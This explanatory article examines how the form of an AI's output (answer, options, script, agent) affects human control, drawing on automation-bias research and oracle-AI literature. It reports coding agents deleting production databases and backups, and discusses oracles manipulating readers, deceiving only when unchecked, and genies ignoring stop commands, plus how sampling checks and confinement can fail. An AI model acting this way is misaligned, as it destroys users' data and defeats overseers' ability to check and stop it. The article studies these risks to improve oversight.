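# Oracle, tool and agent AI: how the form of a system's output affects human control over what is carried out

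## The forms an AI's output can take

Oracle AI, tool AI and agent AI are three ways of dividing work between an AI system and the people who use it. An oracle affects the world only by answering questions. A tool, as Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell used the term, computes which action scores best and reports it with its likely consequences, but does not carry it out. His example, according to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, was Google Maps, which plots a route and leaves the driving to the user. An agent chooses actions and carries them out itself, usually over many steps. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two more types. A genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next, while a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of broad, long-range objectives.

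These terms grew out of a worry about AI systems far more capable than people. If such a system can only talk, a person decides whether to carry out what it proposes. How much protection that gives depends on what the person sees and understands, and on whether they can still stop the action when it is about to begin. The same issue comes up with the AI products of 2026, even in ordinary office tasks.

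### One request, five outputs

A company rents servers and storage from a cloud provider and asks an AI system to cut the monthly bill. Part of the bill is for snapshots, which are stored copies of disks. Most of the company's snapshots are old and worthless, but one holds the only backups of its customer database.

The system might give a factual answer, such as a list of the largest costs. It might offer, say, eight ranked options, each with its predicted saving and side effects. It might write a script, a text file of 40 commands that anyone with the right password can run. Or it might act as an agent and run the 40 commands itself, either asking permission before each one or running them all without asking. Command 27, in the script and for either agent, would delete the snapshot that contains the backups.

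| Output | What the person sees | Decisions | What they must understand to catch the deletion | Last moment to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | The largest costs | As many as their own plan needs | Which snapshots matter, while making that plan | Before they run a command of their own |
| Ranked options | Eight proposals with savings and side effects | One per option | That "delete old snapshots" takes in the only backups | Before someone turns the option into commands and runs them |
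| Script | 40 lines of code | One, or up to 40 for a careful reader | What the identifier on line 27 stands for | Starting the script, or interrupting it before line 27 |
| Agent that asks | One command at a time | 40 | The same identifier, and what the first 26 commands changed | The 27th request |
| Agent that runs everything | At most a scrolling log | One, at the start | The risk of the whole task, before any command exists | Handing over the task, or hitting an off-switch before command 27 |

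Whether forty decisions give a person more control than one depends on how much each command reveals, and command 27, which deletes a snapshot, reveals very little. In the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, this command is a single line containing the instruction and an identifier made of "snap-" and 17 letters and digits. If the command succeeds, it returns no output. A version for PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, asks for confirmation, but the prompt only repeats the identifier and doesn't describe what the snapshot contains. The default answer is yes, and one of the alternatives is "Yes to All".

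To catch the deletion, a person has to look up the identifier. At five minutes per command, checking all 40 would take more than three hours, and the company may find that this costs more than the month's savings. An output is checkable if the people responsible can judge whether it is right or safe before using it, with the time and money they can spare. The script may not be checkable in this sense, even though people can read every line of it.

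The ranked options are easier to read than the script but contain less information. A manager understands "delete old snapshots" at once, but can't tell from the summary that this would delete the only backups unless the system lists that as a side effect. A patient reader of the script could find this out. Commercial software eases the problem by making the options safer. AWS's *Recommended actions* describes a page that lists cost-cutting steps with their estimated monthly savings and lets a person apply up to ten at a time. One step deletes disks that have not been attached to any server for 32 days or more, and the software takes a snapshot of each disk first.

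An approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse one action, has a different weakness because it shows the action without its history. Suppose the company had two copies of its backups and command 12 deleted the first. Command 27 would then do far more harm than its wording suggests, and a person who had forgotten the twelfth prompt could not tell. Someone reading a script can scroll back to earlier commands and read ahead to later ones. Reading ahead may be impossible with an agent, since it can choose command 28 after seeing the result of command 27.

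An agent that carries out every action itself can do damage before anyone can stop it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and the outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that the hosting company's interface let a single call wipe a disk and its backups without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same disk as the live data. To stop the deletion with an off-switch, someone watching the log would have had to recognize the problem and reach the switch within those nine seconds.

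### From advice to action

The factual answer and the ranked options are advice, meaning output that informs a decision but leaves the person to work out and choose the action. The script is an executable plan, complete enough for a person or a machine to carry out as it stands.

Advice and a script differ in how much work they leave to a person. To follow the advice "delete old snapshots", someone at the company has to list the snapshots, pick some and type the commands, and may notice along the way that one has the customer database's name on it. They may also be careless and delete them all, but doing the work gives them chances to notice a problem. People want the script because it saves them this work, but it also removes those chances.

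A recommendation with an "apply" button looks like advice but works like an executable plan. In AWS's cost-cutting software, a person can choose recommended actions and apply them with a click. In November 2025, AWS added rules that apply matching recommendations automatically every day, week or month (AWS, 2025). The text of a recommendation can be the same in both cases, but when a rule applies it, nobody reads it before it takes effect.

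The point of execution is the moment when output becomes action, after which a refusal comes too late. If an agent asks before each command, that point for command 27 is the 27th approval. If a script runs the commands, it is the start of the script, or the instant before line 27 runs if someone is quick enough to interrupt. Whether a refusal comes too late also depends on what the company can undo. After AWS's software deletes a disk, it can rebuild the disk from a snapshot it took beforehand, but AWS warns that this rollback fails if someone has since deleted the snapshot. Most of the 40 commands are mistakes the company could repair, but command 27 destroys what the company would need for the repair.

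Software can also begin carrying out a task before the user expects it to. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, has a plan mode in which it researches a task and writes a plan without changing the user's source files. According to Anthropic's documentation, approving the plan ends that mode and starts the work. One approval option lets the user review each edit, while another has a second AI model review actions instead. A user who approves the plan expecting to see more details first may therefore start the work unintentionally.

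### Form, execution and selection

The cloud-bill example varies the form of the output. Arguments about oracles and agents often conflate this form with who carries the output out and whether the system selects its outputs for their effects on the world.

Claude Code shows that the form of an AI's output depends only loosely on the underlying model. The same agent can plan only, ask before most actions, or proceed with hardly any prompts, and the user switches between these settings with a keystroke. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the point more generally. They take one request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, and vary the user's role over five levels while keeping the model and its software tools the same. At the lowest level, the user does the planning and the agent suggests search terms. At the highest, the agent writes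 the whole report, and the user has a log and an emergency off-switch. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the system is. They add that an agent that needs a simple approval may carry much the same risk as one that needs none. In the cloud example, the two agents do identical damage if the person says yes 40 times.

The form of an output also doesn't determine who acts on it. If a system writes a script, an employee can run it, but so can a scheduling program or another AI system. Feng and colleagues count AI systems among an agent's possible users. A system that only answers questions may therefore have its answers carried out with no person in between.

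Selection is the hardest of these to see from outside. Imagine two systems that each list the company's largest costs. One chooses its words for accuracy, while the other chooses whatever text will lead to the lowest bill next month, taking into account how the reader will react. The second system scores better if it omits that a snapshot holds the only backups, because a reader who knew this would keep paying for the snapshot. Both systems give advice that a person then acts on. Bostrom feared that an oracle might choose its answers in this way, so as to "subtly manipulate us into promoting its own hidden agenda".

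A system can also act without human approval and without pursuing a goal. A rule that deletes unattached disks every week needs no one's approval, yet it only matches disks against criteria and is not designed to influence what people do about the result. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, treats oversight and goal-directedness as separate dimensions. She imagines "autonomous tools", such as a program that reads scientific papers and writes popular science books without aiming at any further outcome.

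The standard names overlap considerably when applied to the example. An oracle could produce the factual answer, the options or the script, since a script is also text. The agent that runs all 40 commands is a genie if it stops when they are done, but becomes more like a sovereign if the company tells it to keep costs down indefinitely. The agent that asks first is a genie that describes beforehand what it is about to do and what it expects to follow. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, even classes oracles as a kind of genie whose one task is answering. Everyday usage is looser still. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

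Grace also sees a limit to previews. A system that is wrong about what people value, and does not know how it is wrong, cannot point them to the detail they would object to. A missing fact can cause the same problem. If the cloud agent has no record that the snapshot is the only backup, its preview of command 27 will read "delete old snapshot" and state the saving.

### The power to refuse

An employee runs the 40-line script without reading it, and line 27 deletes the backups. The employee had the formal power to refuse, and refusing would have saved the backups. But they would also have run the script if line 27 had been harmless, or if it had deleted the customer database itself. The script's contents had no bearing on the decision, so the employee exercised no judgement about them. To make an informed refusal, a person must understand the script well enough to tell line 27 from the other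 39 lines, and must do so before running it.

In economics, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. An employee who runs a 40-line script without reading it keeps formal authority, but real authority has passed to whatever produced the script.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively only with causal power (some action of theirs can avert the harm), epistemic access (they know enough about the risk and how to avert it), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They call a stop button that does not work a "pseudo-option". The employee has full causal power but no epistemic access. An engineer watching the fast agent's log may have the opposite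 problem, because they recognise the identifier but cannot act within nine seconds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether the overseer is able to act from whether an intervention is feasible at that moment, and treats the effort of intervening as part of feasibility.

Power and knowledge may also affect each other. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. What people felt they knew may differ from what they did know, but the result suggests that someone whose approval has become a formality could stop thinking of the outcome as theirs. How often approval is a formality seems to depend on what people are asked to approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject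 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes an evening when he made one informed refusal but failed to make a second. He was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS. To save $5–10 a month, he had put it in the same setup as the platform for his online courses, although the agent had advised keeping them apart. The move used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources by consulting a record of what already exists. That record was still on his old computer, so Terraform began to build everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources and, because he knew that the infrastructure already existed, understood what Terraform was doing and cancelled, though it had already created some duplicates.

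During the clean-up, Grigorev gave the agent the old record so that it could compare it with the current one. He did not notice when the agent replaced the current record with the old one. The agent then said it would remove the duplicates with Terraform's "destroy" command, which "looked logical" to him, and he let it run. Because the old record was in place, the command removed the entire course platform instead of just the duplicates, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic snapshots. AWS restored the database 24 hours later from a copy that was not visible in his account. He now has Claude Code write a plan, reviews it, and runs the commands himself, like the employee with the script. This protects his database only as long as he keeps reviewing the plans.

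## 1978–2014: Research on automated advice and action

Engineers and psychologists studied the difference between automated advice and automated action long before anyone applied it to advanced AI. Their field, human factors, deals with how people work with machines. Much of the early research concerned pilots and control-room operators, who had to supervise automation that was usually right.

### From offering options to acting alone

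Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles that search for objects and recover them. Their report included a ten-step scale for dividing a task between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the scale its best-known wording, in which the computer does roughly the following:

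1. offers no help
2. offers a full set of options
3. narrows the options to a few
4. recommends one
5. carries out its recommendation if the person approves
6. gives the person a limited time to object, then carries it out
7. acts, then tells the person
8. acts, and tells the person only if they ask
9. acts, and determines for itself whether to tell the person
10. decides and acts without regard to the person

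In the middle of the scale, small changes in wording make a large difference to the operator. A computer that offers options leaves the operator to compare them. One that recommends a single option has already made the comparison, but the operator still has to carry it out. If the computer acts on approval, the operator only has to say yes. If it acts unless someone objects before the time runs out, the action goes ahead even when the operator is on the phone or hasn't decided.

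In the cloud-bill example, the agent that asks before each command is at the fifth step. The script is just below it, because an employee still has to start it but doesn't have to do anything else.

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* reports a test of the approval step with thirty pilots. They flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation was about to carry it out wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation carried out the instruction wrongly, particularly when it did more than they expected. Grigorev's mistake with the "destroy" command, which removed a whole platform instead of some duplicates, fits this pattern.

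A system that acts unless someone objects creates a timing problem for the person supervising it. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would have more freedom to choose their paths and controllers would manage only the exceptions. Controllers who step in early have little evidence that anything is wrong, but if they wait for evidence, they may have too little time to solve the problem.

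### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, which a single scale from manual to automatic obscures. Without human help, software might list a company's snapshots and work out which are old, but leave the choice of which to delete entirely to a manager.

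Automated analysis tells people what is happening, while automated selection tells them what to do. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and colleagues compared the two with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's status, and nine had a display that gave commands. Accurate information from either display helped. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display gave commands. The researchers concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

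In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including the icing study. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation in fields such as aviation and process control. Most participants were students. Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means that a result always rises with more automation, and −1 means that it always falls.

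Routine performance improved with more automation (average correlation +0.51). When the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, those who had previously had more automation did worse (−0.34). Awareness of the situation also declined with more automation (−0.29), but less consistently. Of the eleven experiments that measured it, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

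The losses grew when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. Across six experiments that covered this shift, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The team attributed this to people keeping better track of what is going on when they choose actions themselves.

The −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to the meta-analysis's data, only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. In one of those experiments, people had trouble taking over only after using the most automated of three aids, but they were prone to follow wrong advice with all three.

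Some evidence also supports leaving the last stage to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while pilots controlled the weapon's release. These pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation.

Researchers disagree about how well such findings predict behaviour at work. Kaber argued that models of stages and levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning largely accept this critique, and want researchers to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real workplaces face. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies that adjusting the model can address some of Kaber's concerns.

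### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's prompts instead of checking other available information. It leads people to miss problems that the machine fails to report, and to follow instructions that other evidence contradicts. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors.

Eighty students completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid was silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

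Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six. Students without the aid received no wrong instructions, so there was no comparison group for that result.

Even so, the aid improved the overall score. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who worked alone. The aid was right on 88 events, so a student who followed every prompt would have done almost as well. Students corrected between five and six of its twelve failures but made about five mistakes where it was right, so their supervision added very little.

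Excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain this, because the students underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94% on each kind of error. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found no benefit from adding a second crew member, telling students that they must check every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" with each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

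Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulation in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, the pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

A person can also examine the alternatives and still choose the machine's bad suggestion. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots one of three versions of a planning program. Ten pilots had to sketch their own routes, and the computer calculated the fuel and time. Ten could also ask the computer for a route, and ten saw its suggestion automatically. In one scenario, the computer proposed flying between two severe thunderstorms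 because it treated the weather forecast as certain. One of the pilots who had to sketch their own routes chose this one, compared with three of those who could ask for a suggestion and four of those who saw it automatically.

With ten pilots per group, these differences could easily be due to chance, but the pilots' reasoning is still informative. Of the ten who were shown the suggestion automatically, nine worked out more than one kind of route in detail. Several rejected the better route because of turbulence near the end, then fell back on the computer's suggestion, which they examined less critically. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly warn that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent the causes of such errors, and that training does not address all of them.

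Pilots who planned without suggestions also sometimes chose inefficient routes. In another of Layton and colleagues' scenarios, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose one south of a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel than going north. In the thunderstorm scenario, one pilot's detour used 24% more fuel than a more reasonable route.

### Bainbridge's ironies

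In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process smoothly to a new setting, but after years of watching a machine do it, the same person may overshoot and have to correct repeatedly. Operators also learn how the process behaves by running it, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. To take over, they need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Emergencies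 also require more skill than ordinary work because they are unusual.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Alarms can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most investment in training.

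Later work has mostly extended this argument. A review with the same main title, *Ironies of Automation* (2017), describes the problems as still unresolved. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to human factors engineering. Engineers in the field often use training, procedures and automation to reduce variation in how people work, but few of these measures would succeed if people did not adapt them to circumstances. Bainbridge had noticed a related contradiction: companies train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them to provide intelligence.

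Evidence from cars is less uniform. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found that partial automation led to an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

### When the operator could not have done the work

In most of these experiments, people could have done the task without the machine. The pilots knew how to plan a route, and the students could read the gauges. Only some of the findings apply to people who can't do the task themselves, such as a manager who can't write a script.

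The failure to check probably carries over to reviewing a script. Skitka's students could have caught a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. Looking up what a snapshot contains takes far more effort. But the students had only seconds to respond and other tasks to attend to, whereas a script can wait until tomorrow. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The cockpit results may therefore apply more to supervising a fast agent than to reviewing a script.

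The findings about taking over apply less well. The 2014 meta-analysis measured how people resumed a task after the automation had stopped working, but the manager has no earlier skill to fall back on. The meta-analysis would support having the manager choose the commands, but this wouldn't help much if they don't understand what the commands do. The failure would also be harder to notice than a complete breakdown, because a script that deletes the only backups can run without an error message.

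Engineers who used to write such scripts are better placed to review them, but those who have only ever approved scripts may be unable to judge them. Bainbridge reported a similar concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

She also argued that if a company uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate for the task, practice will not give the human supervisor a sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called such supervision "an impossible task". At most, the supervisor can judge whether the decisions seem acceptable in general terms. Having a person carry out the computer's instructions adds nothing if the person acts only as a "transducer", a component that converts one signal into another, because a machine could do that more reliably.

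Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient. For the cloud bill, that could mean deleting snapshots one server at a time instead of in bulk, with a description of the snapshots' contents beside each command.

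## 2007–2014: AI that only answers questions

Bainbridge's "impossible task" was to supervise a computer that makes better decisions than its supervisor. Researchers worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, faced an extreme version of this problem. One recurring proposal was to let such a system answer questions but never act.

### What an oracle was meant to buy

Bostrom was the first to call such a system an oracle, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. He pointed out that narrow oracles already exist, such as pocket calculators, which answer questions about arithmetic, and search engines, which cover a good part of what people know. The oracle he had in mind would answer questions on any subject better than human experts.

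The obvious attraction of an oracle was that people would review its answers before acting on them, a step that designers of other systems have to add. An oracle is also easier to confine than a system that has to act in the physical world, because it needs only a text channel.

Another attraction of an oracle was that it would need fewer human values built in. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the example of libertarians, communists and religious groups each trying to build a safe AI. If the AI acts on its own, each group has to give it most of their values, and the results will differ. But all of them would accept the same oracle if it stayed confined and answered accurately. The paper estimates that a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle. It bases the estimate on Kolmogorov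 complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing, since a program that captured a group's values would have to be very long.

The paper doesn't present this estimate as exact, and it shouldn't be taken too literally, because a short specification can still be very hard to write. "Stay confined and answer accurately" is brief in English, but nobody knew how to turn it into a program.

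### Good answers take powerful search

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, attacked the proposal by disputing the idea that an oracle "wouldn't need any goals at all". To answer a hard question, a system has to decide what to learn, pick out what matters in its data, and find a good answer among a vast number of possible ones. To become very capable, it may also have to improve its own program. Nearly all the possible choices at each of these steps are useless, so a system that reliably reaches good answers must be steering strongly towards them. Yudkowsky didn't mind if people called this something other than a "goal", as long as they accepted that the system needed it.

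He thought people miss this because answering questions feels effortless. Someone who looks at their watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything, but the answer depends on a watch they bought, a skill they learned as a baby and a brain that evolution shaped.

This shows that an oracle needs powerful search, but not that the search is dangerous. A chess program searches millions of positions without trying to acquire more computing power. The danger arises if a system also considers improving its answers by acting in the outside world. LessWrong describes the extreme case, in which an oracle realizes it could answer a question more accurately by turning all the matter around it into computing hardware, which would kill everyone.

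In the discussion below the essay, a reader called Shane described an oracle that would not do this. It would take in data, update an enormous table of probabilities and stop. People could then look up how likely one event was, given another. Shane compared it to a very elaborate version of the file-compression program GZIP. Yudkowsky replied that, to predict the world well, the system would have to find and run programs that describe parts of it. If someone asked what a hostile AI would do, the calculation might contain a working hostile AI. He was "extremely doubtful" that a superintelligence could be passively safe, but he did not call Shane's machine impossible. Shane thought the danger was that users might notice that the predictions would improve if the machine collected its own data, and change it to do so.

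Yudkowsky also questioned whether an oracle would care about the consequences of its answers as its users do. In the cloud-bill example, suppose the company asks which deletion would save the most money. "The large snapshot from March" may be a true answer even if that snapshot holds the only backups. To warn the company about losing them, the oracle needs some understanding of what people value, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary. Otherwise, the users have to spot the problem themselves.

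The same difficulty arises in Luke Muehlhauser's taxonomy of oracles, which LessWrong summarises. An "advisor" tells people what they ought to do, so it needs a full account of human values. A "question-answerer" answers only what it is asked, but it can be hard to distinguish from an advisor. A "predictor" gives probabilities for future data, but its predictions may still influence people.

Designers could give the oracle the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers, but they would have to define which effects count. Yudkowsky objected that any computer has other effects. A spinning hard drive, for example, exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room. If the system treats every such effect as infinitely bad, all its options break the rule, and the rule can't help it choose between them. Bostrom later added that even a good definition might not last,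 because a superintelligence could discover that some of the concepts in it were mistaken, as chemists did with phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things.

Yudkowsky thought that building a safe oracle would take all the theoretical work needed for an AI that shares human values. He did not conclude that building an oracle was impossible, but he was unsure how much extra safety one would provide.

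### Three kinds of precaution

The most detailed analysis was *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom at Oxford. It starts from the premise that human intelligence is probably not the upper limit for machines. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion paper, takes no position on how likely superintelligence is or how engineers might build it, but assumes that a useful oracle would be considerably more intelligent than its programmers, so simple tricks would not work on it. The paper suggests thinking of the oracle as a committee of very clever and persuasive people who work together perfectly at high speed.

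The companion paper sorts the precautions into three types. *Capability control* limits what the oracle can do or find out. It includes physical barriers, limits on the oracle's output, and resetting it after each run, which prevents some long-term plans. The paper recommends crude barriers over sophisticated ones, because an oracle might get past an advanced electronic lock but, without limbs, could not knock down a wall.

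Of the precautions, limiting the output most affects the person reading the answers. An oracle that can only reply "yes", "no" or "undetermined" conveys at most 1.6 bits of information per answer. One that can give a probability to three digits conveys about ten bits, which leaves more room for a hidden message, but people may then need to ask fewer follow-up questions.

*Checks and balances* are meant to catch an oracle that misbehaves. People could ask only questions that they could answer themselves, given enough time, and then check a random sample of the answers. They have to choose the sample after the oracle has replied, because it might behave differently if it could predict which answers they would check. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers are all correct, the true error rate is probably below 0.3%. That is reassuring for most purposes, but 100,000 answers could still include up to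 300 errors, and one of them could be in the answer that matters most. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that the method also can't show whether the oracle is truthful when people are unable to check its answers, since a deceptive oracle could tell the truth only when it expects that they can.

Another check is to put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate. They could lie in many different ways, so agreement suggests that their answer is true. The check fails if all the oracles share a flaw, such as the same faulty definition of a good answer. Bostrom added that the check works better for answers than for actions, because there may be many equally good ways to carry out a task. Two honest systems should agree on whether a snapshot holds the only backups, but they may well write different scripts to cut the bill.

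*Motivational control* shapes the oracle's goals. According to the companion paper, training a system to behave safely is easier than writing down a complete formal goal, but it is harder to understand what training has produced than to check that a system follows a formal goal. The paper still identifies motivational control as the area with the most room for progress. It describes physical confinement as fairly well understood, and checks and balances as too uncertain to rely on.

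Bostrom gave an example of how much the wording of an oracle's goal matters. If the goal is to be as accurate as possible across all the questions it will ever receive, the oracle has an incentive to get people to ask easier ones. He suggested giving it the goal of answering a single question and then shutting down. Later researchers looked for other ways to remove this incentive, including the "counterfactual oracle".

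### Answers that influence the reader

Even if every physical barrier holds, people still read an Oracle's answers and act on them. As one reader of *Dreams of Friendliness* put it, "An Oracle has rather obvious actuators: it produces advice". An actuator is the part of a machine that moves things, and the people who act on the advice fill that role.

To test how well people resist persuasion, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in a series of text conversations, each with a gatekeeper who would receive $10 for keeping him confined. According to the companion paper, he persuaded three of five gatekeepers to release him. Five games with such a small reward are weak evidence about how the staff of a real laboratory would behave. But Yudkowsky had only human powers of persuasion, and the authors expected an oracle to have far more.

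An oracle could also influence people without asking for anything. The companion paper warns that it could push human development in a particular direction through its answers, even if each one is very short. It could supply technology with a flaw that nobody can detect. Or society might depend on it so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. This last danger doesn't require deception, and Bainbridge's work suggests how it could happen, since people who rely on a machine lose the skills they would need to replace it.

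Short answers can also weaken human control. If an employee asks an oracle whether a script is safe to run and it replies "yes", it has little opportunity to manipulate them, but it also gives them no reasons to examine, so they can only trust the answer or ignore it. A page of explanation would give them reasons to check, but also far more material that could mislead them.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". The companion paper calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. That is plausible if the two systems differ only in that the oracle has fewer ways to act. It is less clear once the comparison includes the people who use the system, as Bostrom argued two years later.

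### Blueprints instead of genies

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared oracles with genies and sovereigns. For the people in charge, the main difference is what they receive before any action is taken.

| Type | What reaches people before it acts | Can they confine it? | Can they limit its aims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The answer, which they may or may not use | Yes | Yes |
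| Genie | Nothing after the command, unless it gives a preview | Partly | Partly |
| Sovereign | Nothing after its launch, unless it gives a preview | No | Mostly not |

He considered a genie that can build things only inside a sealed space. Such a barrier would be hard to trust, because the genie would have tools and materials inside. He also doubted that people would gain much from the arrangement, since they could ask an oracle for a blueprint, inspect it and build the thing themselves. That would take longer, but he thought the genie's extra speed was hardly worth the weaker confinement.

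The argument depends on people inspecting a plan before they carry it out. Bostrom acknowledged that if engineers follow a blueprint they don't understand, the result is the same as if a genie had carried it out. A plan can satisfy the literal request in a way that nobody intended, and a user who carries it out causes the same harm as a machine would have. Whether the user notices in time depends on how understandable the plan is and which of its consequences the oracle points out. A second system could explain the plan, but then people would have to trust that system instead.

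Grace was also less confident that people could tolerate the delay. In *Superintelligence 15*, she notes that human oversight slows an AI down little if the AI only has to check in once a day. If a person has to understand and approve every decision about how the AI uses its own resources, the AI could become very slow. More autonomous systems might then outcompete those with good oversight, even if the oversight's benefits to society outweigh its drawbacks.

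Bostrom argued that being able to order a genie to stop, or to undo what it has done, is a largely illusory advantage over a sovereign. A stop command helps if the genie has made an ordinary mistake and still obeys, but not if carrying out the earlier command has become its final goal, because it would then ignore the new one.

### The preview

Bostrom suggested that a genie could describe the likely results of a command and ask for confirmation before carrying it out. He called this a "genie-with-a-preview" and noted that a sovereign could have the same feature. Later in the book, he imagined asking an oracle what a planned sovereign would do if launched. The oracle could show pictures of the future, statistics on well-being and the life stories of randomly selected people, and could point out things nobody had thought to ask about. The designers could then scrap the plan if the future looked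 ruined.

He saw disadvantages in a preview. Rival groups might accept a fair procedure as long as none of them knew its outcome, but reject it once they saw who would lose. People who could adjust every detail might also leave no room for surprise or growth. On balance he favoured a preview, with a simple veto that reviewers could use only a few times.

Grace objected that a genie can't point out a mistake about its user's values if it doesn't know it is making one. She argued that the future is so large and complicated that the genie has to summarise it heavily. If the genie understands the user fairly well, its mistakes are probably subtle, and the user will notice them only if the genie points them out.

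A preview therefore helps most when the system suspects that something might bother the user. Arbital sets the same condition for its task-directed AI, which can ask the user questions before and during a task only if it recognises that the situation is ambiguous. The cloud agent can ask about a snapshot if it doesn't know whether the company still needs it, but it won't ask if it is wrongly certain that the snapshot is worthless.

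Grace's objection is weaker when people don't depend on the system to choose what they see. Bostrom's randomly selected life stories help because the selection doesn't depend on what the system rates as important. But random samples mainly reveal common problems. If a company has 200 snapshots and the preview shows the contents of ten at random, there is only a 5% chance that the one with the backups is among them. A better safeguard is for someone to ask whether any snapshot holds the only copy of something, but to ask that, they must already know what they are afraid of losing. The objection is strongest when neither the system nor the user has identified the relevant question.

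### Misuse and the order of safety

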